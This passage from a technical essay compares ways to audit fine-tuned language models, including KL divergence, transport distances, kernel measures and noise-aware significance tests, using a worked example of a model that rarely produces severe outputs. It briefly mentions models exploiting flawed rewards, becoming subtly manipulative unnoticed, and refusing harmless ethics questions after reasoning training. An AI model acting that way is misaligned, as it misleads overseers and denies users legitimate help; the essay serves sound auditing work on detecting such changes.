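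*Sparse but Critical* reports similar results for the less restrictive recipe, which changed the model more. Swapping about 280 of the fine-tuned model's tokens (7.8%) into each of the base model's solutions raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to over 44%. In the other direction, about 173 of the base model's tokens brought accuracy back down to 8%. On AIME 2025, 13 tokens from the more restrictively trained model raised accuracy from 5% to over 14%, slightly above the 12.7% that the fine-tuned model reached alone. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so the gain did not depend on a single token.

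Most of these changes reordered tokens that the base model already ranked highly. Where the two models' predictions clearly differed, the fine-tuned model's most likely token was among the base model's top three in more than 80% of cases under one recipe and more than 90% under the other. Such changes produce moderate probability ratios, so neither KL nor the maximum log-ratio will be extreme, even though the changes at least tripled accuracy.

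The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model twice with different limits on how strongly each update could raise a token's probability. The tighter limit left more positions unchanged but produced larger divergences at the positions that changed most. Both patterns could have the same average divergence, so it makes sense to report the spread across positions as well.

Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Rebellious Student*, saw a similar concentration when they compared a model's predictions with and without extra information about the correct solution. They proved, for an idealised version of that comparison, that a small KL at a position means the choice of token there has little influence on whether the answer is right. A large KL does not guarantee that the choice has much influence, and may reflect only formatting, as in Kempf and colleagues' comparison of two Gemini versions.

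### KL and trustworthiness in reasoning models

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether KL on sensitive prompts could give developers early warning of harm. The study covers chat models that developers had turned into reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The developers had used reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, or distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs. Kini and colleagues measured KL(fine-tuned‖base) for one 1.5-billion-parameter model per method, but averaged the behaviour scores over several models per method.

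The table shows their results with neutral instructions. The ethics prompts asked for a verdict on everyday moral situations, so there was no reason to refuse.

| Training method | KL on ethics prompts (nats) | Ethics accuracy | Ethics refusals | KL on toxicity prompts (nats) | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat models) | 0 | 59.1% | 0.5% | 0 | 17.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 19.3 | 53.3% | 15.8% | 345.7 | 31.4% |
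| Distillation | 26.6 | 52.5% | 32.0% | 357.4 | 20.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 409.6 | 25.7% | 82.7% | 474.2 | 41.9% |

On the ethics prompts, models with a larger KL are less accurate and refuse needlessly more often. On the toxicity prompts, a larger KL only partly corresponds to worse behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning has the largest KL and the most added toxicity, but distillation has a slightly larger KL than reinforcement learning and much less added toxicity. Distillation's toxicity score is close to that of the original chat models despite a KL of 357 nats.

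Length explains some of this, because reasoning models write long passages before they answer and small differences at each token add up. A model that reasons differently can therefore have a very large KL even if its final answers are much the same. Kini and colleagues scored only the final answers for toxicity, so restricting KL to those answers would be a fairer comparison. This is difficult because the probability of an answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could lead to it.

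Other results in the study suggest that the link between KL and behaviour is not simple. Supervised fine-tuning had by far the largest KL on every set of prompts where Kini and colleagues measured it, yet the rate of stereotyped answers under neutral instructions barely changed, from 4.9% to 4.5%. Reinforcement learning raised that rate to 14.4%. Distillation made models better at protecting private data, reducing the leak rate from 22.4% to 5.1% when the prompt included examples of refusing to disclose personal details. Kini and colleagues did not measure KL on the stereotyping or privacy prompts, so these results show only that KL on one set of prompts is a poor guide to behaviour on another.

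They describe their KL analysis as diagnostic, not causal, and recommend reporting KL next to trustworthiness scores. That seems right, because results from three methods, with one model for each, can show that a very large KL deserves investigation, but not that a moderate one is safe.

### KL as a predictor of forgetting

The best evidence that KL tracks something important comes from research on forgetting, the loss of old skills when a model learns a new one. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. Reinforcement learning preserved old skills much better than supervised fine-tuning did at the same performance on the new task. They concluded that the training method affects forgetting mainly by changing KL(base‖fine-tuned), measured on prompts from the new task. If this holds, a developer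 could use this KL to predict forgetting without testing the old skills.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from a very small network. Shenfeld and colleagues trained it to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even digit counts as a correct answer for an even digit, so the network can solve the task with several different patterns of answers. KL(base‖fine-tuned) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, KL(fine-tuned‖base) explained 93%, and total variation distance explained 80%. Measures of weight change explained at most 58%.

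Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which set of correct answers was closest to the original network in KL and used it for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the experiment deliberately changed the KL while keeping the training method the same. In the language models, KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, and they attribute the rest to noisy estimates.

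*Retaining by Doing* (2025) later found a looser relationship between KL and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across two small models, three tasks and three training methods. Reinforcement learning again had the smallest KL and the least forgetting. But when a Qwen model learned from multiple-choice questions, training on its own correct answers gave a KL of 3.0 and a 14.0% drop in other skills, while training on supplied answers gave a KL of 9.2 and a drop of only 11.9%.

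In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) taught models new facts from news-style and biomedical documents. The correlation between KL and forgetting ranged from −0.55 to +0.54, depending on the model, the documents and the skill, but each correlation was calculated from only six data points, so even the strongest could easily be chance. Their experiments with a KL penalty during training are more informative. The penalty almost eliminated one small Qwen model's decline in mathematics performance after training on the news documents, but a Llama model trained with the penalty followed instructions slightly worse than one trained without it.

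Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, reported an exception in which their reinforcement-learning model retained more old skills than their supervised one despite a larger KL. They suggest that preserving a model's internal circuits matters more than preserving its outputs. But they tested a single model, began the reinforcement learning from the supervised model, and measured KL on prompts for old skills, so their test differed from the one in *RL's Razor*.

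The studies support using KL to tell gentle training from drastic training, but they give much less reason to trust it for comparing two similar runs. All of them measured lost skills rather than new harmful behaviour.

### KL from a trusted model as a safety measure

If an organisation has tested a model for months and trusts it, another model close to it should be nearly as safe, so limiting KL divergence from the trusted model looks like an easy form of protection. Developers already penalise KL divergence in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the penalty helps to keep the model's text fluent and to stop it from exploiting flaws in the reward.

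Jung and colleagues showed that such a limit also caps the rise in every kind of harm. One way to calculate a cap is Pinsker's inequality, under which total variation, and therefore the change in any event's probability, is at most √(KL / 2). *TMS* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method, applies the same idea to any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of harmless answers.

A KL limit gives weak protection against rare harms. At model R's KL of 0.0016 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows the severe-output rate to rise by up to 2.9 percentage points from 0.01%. A more exact calculation that accounts for the starting rate lowers the maximum to about 0.11%, which is R's actual rate. But a useful limit must also allow harmless changes such as model S's, which has a KL of 0.0888 nats. A limit that loose would also allow a model that did severe harm in 2% of its responses, or 200,000 times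 a day.

KL can be more useful when measured on prompts chosen for their risk. Kini and colleagues note that a limit on average KL may not prevent harmful changes on rare or adversarial inputs. In the version of the example where all severe outputs are responses to desperate users, who send 1% of prompts, R's KL on those prompts is at least about 0.17 nats. If S changes style equally everywhere, its KL on the same prompts is about 0.09 nats, so R now ranks above S. This works only if the auditor knows which prompts to examine, and it gives up KL's main attraction, that it requires no list of dangers.

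A second objection is that KL measures a change in wording, while people care about consequences. A KL penalty discourages gibberish, but a model can still reason towards a harmful action in text that stays close to fluent, ordinary writing. The swapping experiments make this plausible, since a few dozen ordinary-looking tokens were enough to change whether a solution succeeded. Those experiments concerned mathematics, so they don't show how many tokens it would take to change harmful behaviour. The penalty can also fail when the reward is flawed. If the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get an extremely high score with very little KL.

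A limit on KL can also block improvements. Instruction tuning teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests, but it can produce a large KL. On questions about recent news, Kini and colleagues found a KL of 13.4 nats between a pretrained Qwen model and its instruction-tuned chat version, more than reinforcement learning (8.5) or distillation (12.3) later added.

Finally, a fine-tuned model that stays close to a trusted model keeps that model's faults. If its KL divergence from the base model in the example were zero, it would still produce 1,000 severe outputs a day.

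## Comparing sampled outputs: transport distances and the cost function

KL divergence and related divergences compare two models' probabilities for the same output but ignore how similar different outputs are. *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na et al., 2026) illustrates this with a model that describes a picture of a small cat. The original model usually answers "cat", one altered model usually answers "kitten", and another usually answers "table". Jensen-Shannon divergence puts both altered models equally far from the original, and KL divergence is infinite for both, although only "table" is wrong.

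Transport distances take the similarity between outputs into account and can be estimated from samples alone, even when no two responses are identical. But the auditor has to supply a cost function, which sets how far apart two individual outputs are. In the worked example, whether model S or model R is further from the base model depends on the cost function chosen.

### Transport plans

The Wasserstein distance between the base and fine-tuned models' output distributions is the minimum cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability between outputs.

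A transport plan π lists how much probability moves from each output x to each output y. The amounts can't be negative. Those leaving x must add up to the base model's probability of x, and those arriving at y to the fine-tuned model's probability of y. Probability that stays where it is costs nothing. If c(x, y) is the cost of moving one unit of probability from x to y, the distance is

W = minimum over all valid plans of Σ π(x, y) × c(x, y)

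Suppose the cost of moving a unit of probability is the distance between embeddings, a plain answer (A) and an answer in another style (B) are 0.3 apart, and a severe output (D) is 1 away from everything else. The lowest-cost plan for model S moves 0.2 from A to B, at a cost of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. For model R, it moves 0.001 from B to D, at a cost of 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. Another plan for R moves 0.001 from A to D and refills A from B, but its cost is 0.0013, and the transport distance is the lowest cost of any plan.

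With n responses from each model, each response has a probability of 1/n. The optimal plan then pairs each base-model response with one fine-tuned response so that the average cost of a pair is as low as possible. Finding this pairing is slow for large samples, so researchers often add a term that favours spreading probability over many pairs, which makes the calculation much faster. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) used this shortcut to compare human-written biographies with generated ones. The shortcut slightly distorts the result, and two identical samples generally don't get a distance of exactly zero, so an auditor should also use it to compare the base model with itself.

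A transport distance can also compare next-token probabilities, with a cost for each pair of tokens. Na and colleagues used one to replace the KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They kept the 128 most likely tokens from each model and limited the cost table to near neighbours, and each training step took only 2.5% longer than with KL.

### Scores on a single scale

If every output has a score on one scale, nobody needs to search for the cheapest plan. The cumulative curve of a model, F(t), gives the probability of a score of t or lower. The Wasserstein distance is the area between the two models' curves:

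W = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt

*Multi-Dimensional Wasserstein Distance Implementation in Scipy* (2025) demonstrates this with a drawing of the two curves and the plan between them. This holds because, if 99% of the base model's scores are at or below some point t but only 98.9% of the fine-tuned model's are, any plan must move at least 0.1% of the probability up past t. Adding up these crossings along the whole scale gives the amount of probability moved times the distance it moved.

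Suppose a judge gives A and B a severity score of 0, a mildly rude answer (C) a score of 1 and a severe output (D) a score of 100. The base model's curve is at 0.99 between scores 0 and 1, and at 0.9999 between 1 and 100. Model R's curve is at 0.989 and 0.9989 over the same ranges. The gap is 0.001 everywhere from 0 to 100, so the area between the two curves is 0.1. Model S has the same curve as the base model, so its distance is 0.

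In R all the movement is upwards, so the distance equals the rise in average severity, from 0.0199 to 0.1199. If some outputs became more severe and others less, the distance would be larger than the change in the average, because opposite movements don't cancel unless they leave the score distribution unchanged. Like other distances, it doesn't show whether the model got better or worse, so an auditor should also report the change in average severity.

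### What each cost does to models S and R

The table gives the distance from the base model under each cost function. The rows use different units, so distances can be compared only within a row.

| Cost of moving from one output to another | Model S | Model R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 if the outputs are the same, 1 if they differ | 0.200 | 0.001 |
| Distance between embeddings | 0.060 | 0.001 |
| Distance between embeddings, order 2 | 0.134 | 0.032 |
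| Distance between embeddings, infinite order | 0.3 | 1 |
| Steps on the scale harmless, rude, severe | 0 | 0.002 |
| Difference in severity score | 0 | 0.1 |
| Difference in severity score, order 2 | 0 | 3.13 |

The first row is total variation. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018), a standard textbook, treats it as a special case of optimal transport in which every change has the same cost. Anyone who reports total variation has therefore chosen a cost function. This one counts swapping a paragraph for bullet points as much as swapping a kind answer for encouragement to commit suicide.

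Embedding distance corrects this a little. A change of style is a shorter move than a change of meaning, so S's distance falls from 200 times R's to 60 times R's. S's distance is 0.2 times the cost of a style change, and R's is 0.001 times the cost of a severe output, so the two are equal only if the cost of a severe output is 200 times that of a style change. With the cost of a style change at 0.3, a severe output would have to be at a distance of 60 from everything else.

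Ordinary embeddings can't produce such a ratio unless they place the two styles very close together. Cosine distance, a common choice based on the angle between two embeddings, never exceeds 2, so the distance between the styles would have to be 0.01 or less. The assumed distance of 1 to a severe output may also be too large. A response that talks a desperate user into suicide and one that talks the user out of it share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so an embedding model might well place them close together.

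The formula for the distance between two embeddings seems to matter much less. Na and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to write summaries. GPT-4 chose its summaries over those of a KL-trained model in 60.8% of comparisons when the cost was straight-line distance and in 64.4% when it was cosine distance. That difference is within the variation between their runs. *OTROPE* (2026) uses transport to estimate how well a chatbot would perform from data on other chatbots. Its estimates were about as accurate when the cost added up the differences in each coordinate as when it was straight-line distance. Both experiments kept the same embeddings, so texts that were close under one formula mostly stayed close under the other.

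*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) notes that the choice of cost entirely determines the geometry of a transport distance. For text, it uses a nested version, in which the cost between two documents comes from solving a smaller transport problem. That cost still depends on meaning and wording. Replacing it with a cost based on harm can reverse the ranking of two models, as the last rows of the table show.

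Survey researchers often measure the distance between answers by counting steps on an ordered scale. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), which compares language models' answers with people's, moving probability to the next option adds less to the distance than moving it three options away. On a scale of harmless, rude and severe, R moves 0.001 of the probability two steps, which gives a distance of 0.002. Two answers in every thousand going from harmless to rude would give the same distance, because counting steps treats that change as being as bad as going from rude to severe.

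Using differences in severity score as the cost replaces that assumption with another, about how many rude outputs equal one severe output. With scores of 1 and 100, one severe output counts as much as 100 rude ones. If 10% of all responses turned from polite to mildly rude, the distance would be 0.1, the same as for R. An operator would respond to these two changes very differently, so the severe-output rate is needed alongside the distance. The distance does limit how much the average severity of the worst outputs can have risen, but the limit is loose when they are a very small share of all outputs.

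An auditor who cares about both style and harm can add the costs together, with a weight λ on severity:

c(x, y) = embedding distance + λ × difference in severity score

S's distance stays at 0.06 and R's becomes 0.001 + 0.1λ. The two distances are equal at λ = 0.59, where the cost of a severe output is again 200 times that of a style change. R is further from the base model than S only when the weight λ is above 0.59.

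### Higher powers of the cost

Wasserstein distances also come in orders. The formula for order p raises each cost to the power p and takes the p-th root at the end:

W(p) = (minimum over all valid plans of Σ π(x, y) × c(x, y)^p)^(1/p)

A higher order gives more weight to long moves. With the embedding cost, order 2 gives √(0.2 × 0.3²) = 0.134 for S and √(0.001 × 1²) = 0.032 for R, so S's distance is about 4 times R's, down from 60 times at order 1. The two distances would now be equal if the cost of a severe output were only √200, or about 14, times that of a style change. With the embedding costs unchanged, R's distance exceeds S's above an order of about 4.4.

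Some researchers leave out the final square root and report the squared distance, which makes S's lead 18-fold. A ratio between two distances means little unless the author states whether the distances are squared.

At infinite order, the distance is the length of the longest unavoidable move in the plan. That is 0.3 for S and 1 for R, so R ranks first. This distance has the same drawback as the maximum log-ratio, because one extra severe output in a trillion responses would also give a distance of 1.

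Order 2 is more useful with severity scores. At order 1, model R and a model that turned 10% of its answers mildly rude were both 0.1 from the base model. At order 2, R's distance is 3.13 and the rude model's is 0.32. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) points out that on a single scale, the plan that matches outputs in order of score, lowest with lowest and highest with highest, is optimal at every order. For R, this plan moves 0.001 of the probability from a score of 0 to 1 and another 0.001 from 1 to 100, instead of moving 0.001 straight from 0 to 100. Both routes give the same distance at order 1, but the two-part route gives a slightly smaller one at order 2, so R's distance is 3.13 and not 3.16.

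Giving severe outputs extra weight makes the estimated distance less reliable. A sample of 1,000 responses from R has about a one in three chance of containing no severe output, in which case the order-2 distance on severity scores will usually be well below 1. A single severe output raises it to about 3.

### Energy distance and maximum mean discrepancy

Energy distance avoids the search for a cheapest plan. It needs only average costs between pairs of responses:

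E = 2 × average c(X, Y) − average c(X, X′) − average c(Y, Y′)

Here X and X′ are two independent responses from the base model, and Y and Y′ are two from the fine-tuned model. The last two terms account for differences between responses from the same model. With the embedding cost, and leaving out rude and severe outputs, the average distance is 0.146 between a response from the base model and one from S, 0.122 between two from the base model, and 0.147 between two from S. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 0.1464 − 0.1218 − 0.1470 = 0.024.

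For model R the same formula gives 0.000002, so S is 12,000 times as far from the base model. When a single amount of probability m moves between two kinds of output, the energy distance is 2 × m² × c, and squaring a small m makes it much smaller. The cost assigned to a severe output would have to be 40,000 times that of a style change for the two models to be equally far from the base model. Some researchers take the square root of the energy distance, which reduces the ratio between S and R to about 110, still larger than under the ordinary Wasserstein distance. With the severity cost, S scores 0 and R scores 0.0002.

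On a single scale, energy distance is twice the area under the squared gap between the two cumulative curves. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025), another textbook, describes the wider family of distances made by raising this gap to different powers. These are easily confused with higher-order Wasserstein distances, which instead raise the cost of each move to a power. Raising the cost gives rare, distant moves, and so rare harms, more weight, while raising the gap in probability gives them less.

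Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, uses a kernel, a function k(x, y) that is higher for more similar outputs:

MMD² = average k(X, X′) + average k(Y, Y′) − 2 × average k(X, Y)

Two models have a large MMD if outputs are more similar within each model than between the models. There seems to be no cost in this formula, but the kernel contains one:

c(x, y) = k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2 × k(x, y)

If an amount of probability m moves between two kinds of output, MMD² is m² × c, half the energy distance for that cost. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) proved that the link holds in general. Given a suitable cost, such as straight-line distance, and any fixed reference output z, the kernel

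k(x, y) = ½ × [c(x, z) + c(y, z) − c(x, y)]

makes MMD² equal to half the energy distance. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) also describes the reverse direction, from kernel to distance. Choosing a kernel therefore amounts to choosing a cost function, though the auditor may not notice having done so.

The most common kernel is the Gaussian, exp(−d² / 2σ²), where d is the distance between two outputs and σ is a width that the auditor sets. The corresponding cost is 2 × (1 − exp(−d² / 2σ²)), which never exceeds 2, however far apart the outputs are. If an auditor applies it to severity scores with σ = 1, the cost is 0.79 for going from 0 to 1 and 2 for going from 0 to 100. A severe output with a score of 100 then counts only two and a half times as much as a rude one with a score of 1. With σ = 100, it counts nearly 8,000 times as much. A popular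 rule of thumb sets σ to the median distance between sampled outputs, but here that median is zero because nearly all outputs have the same score.

Some methods use an algorithm to choose the distance. In the auditing test by Richter and colleagues, for example, a neural network learns it from the judged scores.

### How the choices compare in practice

The oldest of these comparisons concerns MAUVE, which scores how closely machine-written text resembles human writing. MAUVE embeds each text and clusters the embeddings. It then compares how often human and machine texts fall into each cluster, using KL divergence from each distribution to a range of mixtures of the two. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and higher scores mean closer resemblance. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested it on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and tried transport distances as alternatives.

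Transport computed directly on the embeddings, with squared distance as the cost, gave two wrong results. Under nucleus sampling, the medium-sized GPT-2 came out further from human writing than the small one. Machine text also came out closer to human writing as it got longer, although GPT-2 tends to wander off topic. Clustering the embeddings first and measuring transport between the clusters corrected both errors. However, it introduced another by placing small and medium models with nucleus sampling above larger models without it, which the human raters did not do.

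Direct transport had a rank correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how human-like the texts were, and standard MAUVE had 0.86. The rankings covered only eight combinations of model and sampling method, so this gap is no reason to prefer either. The choice of embedding had a much larger effect. When Pillutla and colleagues replaced the language model's embeddings with measures of shared strings of tokens, MAUVE's correlation with the ratings fell to 0.50 for one measure and 0.29 for another. Averaged word embeddings did slightly better than the language model's, at 0.93. But these ignore word order, so MAUVE would give a set of texts the same score if the words within each text were shuffled, a change any reader would notice.

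In a larger comparison, *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) gave 32 recent models from six families the same 10,000 prompts and computed the distance between every pair of models in four ways. Their main measure is the average embedding distance between two models' responses to the same prompt. The table shows how closely the other measures agreed with it over the 496 pairs.

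| Alternative measure | Rank correlation with the main measure |
|---|---|
| MMD between the token embeddings of two responses | 0.98 |
| One-number summary of each pair's prompt-by-prompt distances | 0.92 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein, which ignores which response answered which prompt | 0.77 |
| Main measure with three other embedding models | 0.92 to 0.93 |

Gromov-Wasserstein compares the pattern of distances among one model's responses with the pattern among the other's. It agreed least, probably because it ignores which responses answer the same prompt, and that pairing carries much of the information. Replacing the embedding model, even with one 73 times smaller, changed the ranking only slightly.

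This is good evidence that an auditor who wants a broad map of how models differ can use any reasonable embedding. It is weak evidence that any embedding will do for comparing a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. The main measure uses the first part of the energy distance but omits the subtraction, so it would usually give a nonzero distance between two copies of the same model. This hardly matters for models as different as GPT-2 and GPT-5.2, but in the worked example the measure would give 0.122 for two copies of the base model and 0.146 for the base model and S. Agreement between the measures also shows little about rare harms. In 10,000 responses, model R would produce about 11 severe outputs and the base model one, and ten extra severe outputs barely affect an average over 10,000, whichever embedding is used.

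Survey questions give the clearest case for a cost function that reflects the order of the answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a shift from "strongly agree" to "agree" should count for less than a shift to "strongly disagree". KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence treat the options as unrelated labels, so they can't distinguish the two shifts. Czolgowski and Iyasele therefore used Wasserstein distance to compare models' answers, before and after fine-tuning, with those of human respondents to the World Values Survey. They asked each model to answer as 63 kinds of person, defined by country, sex, age and education.

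Bielik, a Polish model, was fine-tuned on the five groups of people whose answers it had reproduced worst. The distance fell by 16.8%, and all five groups improved. But five different groups then became the worst cases, with elderly Chinese respondents replacing elderly Americans. A suitable cost function did not prevent this change, which was visible only when the results were broken down by group.

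Switching between total variation and an ordered cost can also change how convincing a result looks. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) studies two ways to get a model's answers to survey questions on behalf of a group. One reads the model's probabilities for the option letters, and the other has the model write out a percentage for each option. The paper proposes a mixture of the two, and scores each method by how often its top answer matches the model's own most likely answer, minus its distance from the human answers.

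With total variation as the distance, the mixture beat both of its ingredients in 17 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. With Wasserstein distance over the ordered options, it won 13 of 18. It still had the best average for all six models, but its lead shrank. For GPT-4.1 on questions about American politics and society, the lead over the letter probabilities fell from 0.25 to 0.09. The letter probabilities tend to concentrate on a single option, usually next to the one that most people chose. Total variation counts that as a complete miss, while an ordered cost counts it as one step. (Liu and colleagues also refitted the mixture for the new distance, so the change of distance was not the only difference.)

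Distances between embeddings can also fail as predictors. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained detectors to recognise ChatGPT's writing and tested them on text from five other models. They measured how far each model's text was from ChatGPT's using KL divergence, Wasserstein distance of order 2 and Fréchet distance, with the embeddings approximated by normal distributions. The detectors tended to lose less accuracy on models whose text was further from ChatGPT's, the opposite of what the researchers expected. On two sets of questions, all six correlations between distance and loss of accuracy were negative, from −0.30 to −0.44. Several detectors lost the most accuracy on two Qwen models, which were the closest to ChatGPT.

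These results don't show that greater distance makes text easier to detect. Only one of the six correlations was statistically significant. Under the bell-curve approximation, Fréchet distance is the square of the Wasserstein distance, so it ranks the models identically and adds no evidence. There were only five source models, and each model's distance is repeated for every detection program. The study does show that an embedding distance needs testing against the outcome of interest before anyone uses it as a warning sign. Here the outcome depended on the features that each program had learned to recognise, and there was no particular reason to expect a general-purpose embedding to reflect them.

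### Who decides which differences matter

One objection to the whole approach is that an auditor must already know which differences matter to set a good cost, and finding that out may have been the reason for measuring. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call this ground-metric circularity in *Visual Text Compression as Measure Transport*. They study shortening a model's input by turning text into images, and considered using Wasserstein distance to measure how much information this loses. A useful cost would have to treat "2023" and "2024" as far apart wherever the year affects the answer, but the purpose of the measurement was to identify such cases.

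Tang and colleagues add that the same distance can do more harm in some tasks than in others. Slightly blurring the text may not affect a multiple-choice question, but it can ruin a task that requires copying an exact phrase. They therefore gave up on computing a Wasserstein distance, defined the loss as the drop in task performance, and built a simple formula to predict it.

The circularity is less of a problem for an auditor looking for known harms, who already knows that encouraging suicide is worse than using bullet points and wants to find out whether fine-tuning made the harm more common. Distances without an explicit cost function still involve a judgement about which changes matter. Total variation weights every change equally, an embedding weights changes by the similarities learned from its training data, and a Gaussian kernel sets its weights implicitly through σ.

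A severity cost makes the judgement explicit, so other people can dispute it. Someone who thinks a severe output is 1,000 times as bad as a rude one, rather than 100 times, can change the score, which raises R's distance from 0.1 to 1. A ratio of ten gives 0.01. An auditor can publish all three figures. A severity cost can also address the point about tasks, because a judge can read the prompt along with the response and give the same words a higher score when they answer a desperate user.

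But the objection still holds for harms that nobody anticipated. If fine-tuning made a model subtly manipulative and the judge's rubric didn't cover manipulation, the severity distance could be zero, while embedding distance or total variation might reflect the change. If the embedding distance is large and the severity distance is near zero, that is a reason to read a sample of the changed responses before concluding that only the style is different.

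## Telling a real change from sampling and judging noise

The distances given so far for models S and R come from their true probabilities. An auditor has only samples, and two samples from the same model differ by chance. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, notes that the results of testing one model twice can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

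### The noise floor

The noise floor is the distance measured between two independent samples from the same unchanged model. Suppose an auditor draws two samples of 1,000 responses each from the base model in the worked example and computes total variation from the share of each kind of output. The true distance is zero, but the share of plain answers will typically differ between the samples by one or two percentage points, the other shares will differ too, and total variation will average about 0.018. Total variation can't be negative, so chance differences in either direction raise it. Wasserstein distance has the same problem, as does KL divergence computed from counts.

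Model S's true distance of 0.2 is far above this floor. Model R's true distance is 0.001, so comparing 1,000 of its responses with 1,000 from the base model will give about 0.018, the same as for an unchanged model. The floor falls with the square root of the number of responses, so lowering it to 0.001 takes about 330,000 from each model. An auditor therefore has to measure the floor with the same sample size as the real comparison.

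Some measures have no upward bias. For an unchanged model, the unbiased estimate of energy distance averages zero and is sometimes slightly negative, as Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. The difference between two average scores also averages zero. Both still vary from sample to sample, and the auditor needs to know by how much.

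If nothing has changed, both models give every response the same probability, so the KL divergence computed from their token probabilities should be exactly zero. Hardware differences can still produce a nonzero value. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) reports a test that ran one model on two machines at a temperature of zero. The outputs diverged after a few hundred tokens because the machines added up the same numbers in a different order.

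### Where the noise comes from

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources. Prediction noise arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, and data noise because the test contains one set of questions and not another equally good one. With n questions and K responses to each,

variance of the average score = (variance between questions + variance within a question / K) / n

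Sampling more responses per question reduces only the second term of the variance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Compared with one response per question, two responses cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

Miller gives another reason not to lower the temperature for a test. In a true-or-false test with the same spread of difficulty, setting the temperature to zero removes the variation within each question but triples the variation between questions, because every question's score becomes either 0 or 1.

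Giving both models the same questions removes much of the data noise, because a hard question lowers both scores. Wang illustrates this with two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. An unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 percentage points to reach significance at the 5% level. Comparing the models question by question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each question reduces it to between 2 and 4. In most of Wang's comparisons, prediction noise was larger than data noise once the questions were paired, so collecting repeated answers is worthwhile when the set of questions is fixed.

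A judge adds its own noise if its score for the same response varies from one occasion to the next. A constant bias matters less, because it affects both models' scores and mostly cancels in the comparison.

### From a same-model test to a smallest detectable change

A careful comparison starts by sampling the base model twice on the same prompts. The expected difference between the two sets of scores is zero, even if the judge is biased, because both sets are produced and scored in the same way. A clear difference therefore points to a fault in the procedure. In Kaplan's study, a judge scored responses to 220 prompts on a seven-point scale, and the two samples differed by 0.05 points, well within the range expected by chance.

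Kaplan added a second check using speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them under a rule that leaves the output distribution unchanged. Any difference in this check therefore had to come from the software, and the check exposed two defects during development.

The auditor then compares the base and fine-tuned models prompt by prompt. To estimate the uncertainty in the difference between them, software draws questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the test contains, then recomputes the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. The software should draw each question with all its paraphrases and repeated answers, because scores on the same question tend to rise and fall together. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about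 each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty.

A permutation test can show whether the distance is larger than chance would produce. If fine-tuning changed nothing, the labels "base" and "fine-tuned" are interchangeable. The software swaps them at random within each prompt, recomputes the distance and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the observed one. The upward bias of distances such as total variation does not invalidate the test, because the shuffled distances have it too.

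*Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) used such a test to check whether fine-tuning had stopped small models from answering Bangla exam questions in English. The test swapped the labels for all nine answers to a question together, repeating this 200,000 times. The 2-billion-parameter model's rate of mostly English answers fell from 44.0% to 0.2%, far more than chance could explain.

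*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) shows how sensitive these tests can be. It compared texts with maximum mean discrepancy, using a kernel that counts the positions where two texts have the same token. The test distinguished a Llama model fine-tuned for a single pass through 1,000 samples from the original more than half the time. The texts compared were continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs, and the result held even when the model was fine-tuned on computer code.

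The last figure to calculate is the smallest detectable change, usually the change that the test would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for significance at the 5% level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. Distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent responses from each model. By the same formula, distinguishing model R's severe-output rate from the base model's takes about 9,400.

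### A test that allows the auditor to stop at any time

These tests assume that the auditor chose the number of samples in advance. An auditor who checks after every batch and stops at the first significant result will get far more false alarms than the nominal 5%. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a conventional test applied at the 5% level after every new observation raised a false alarm in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

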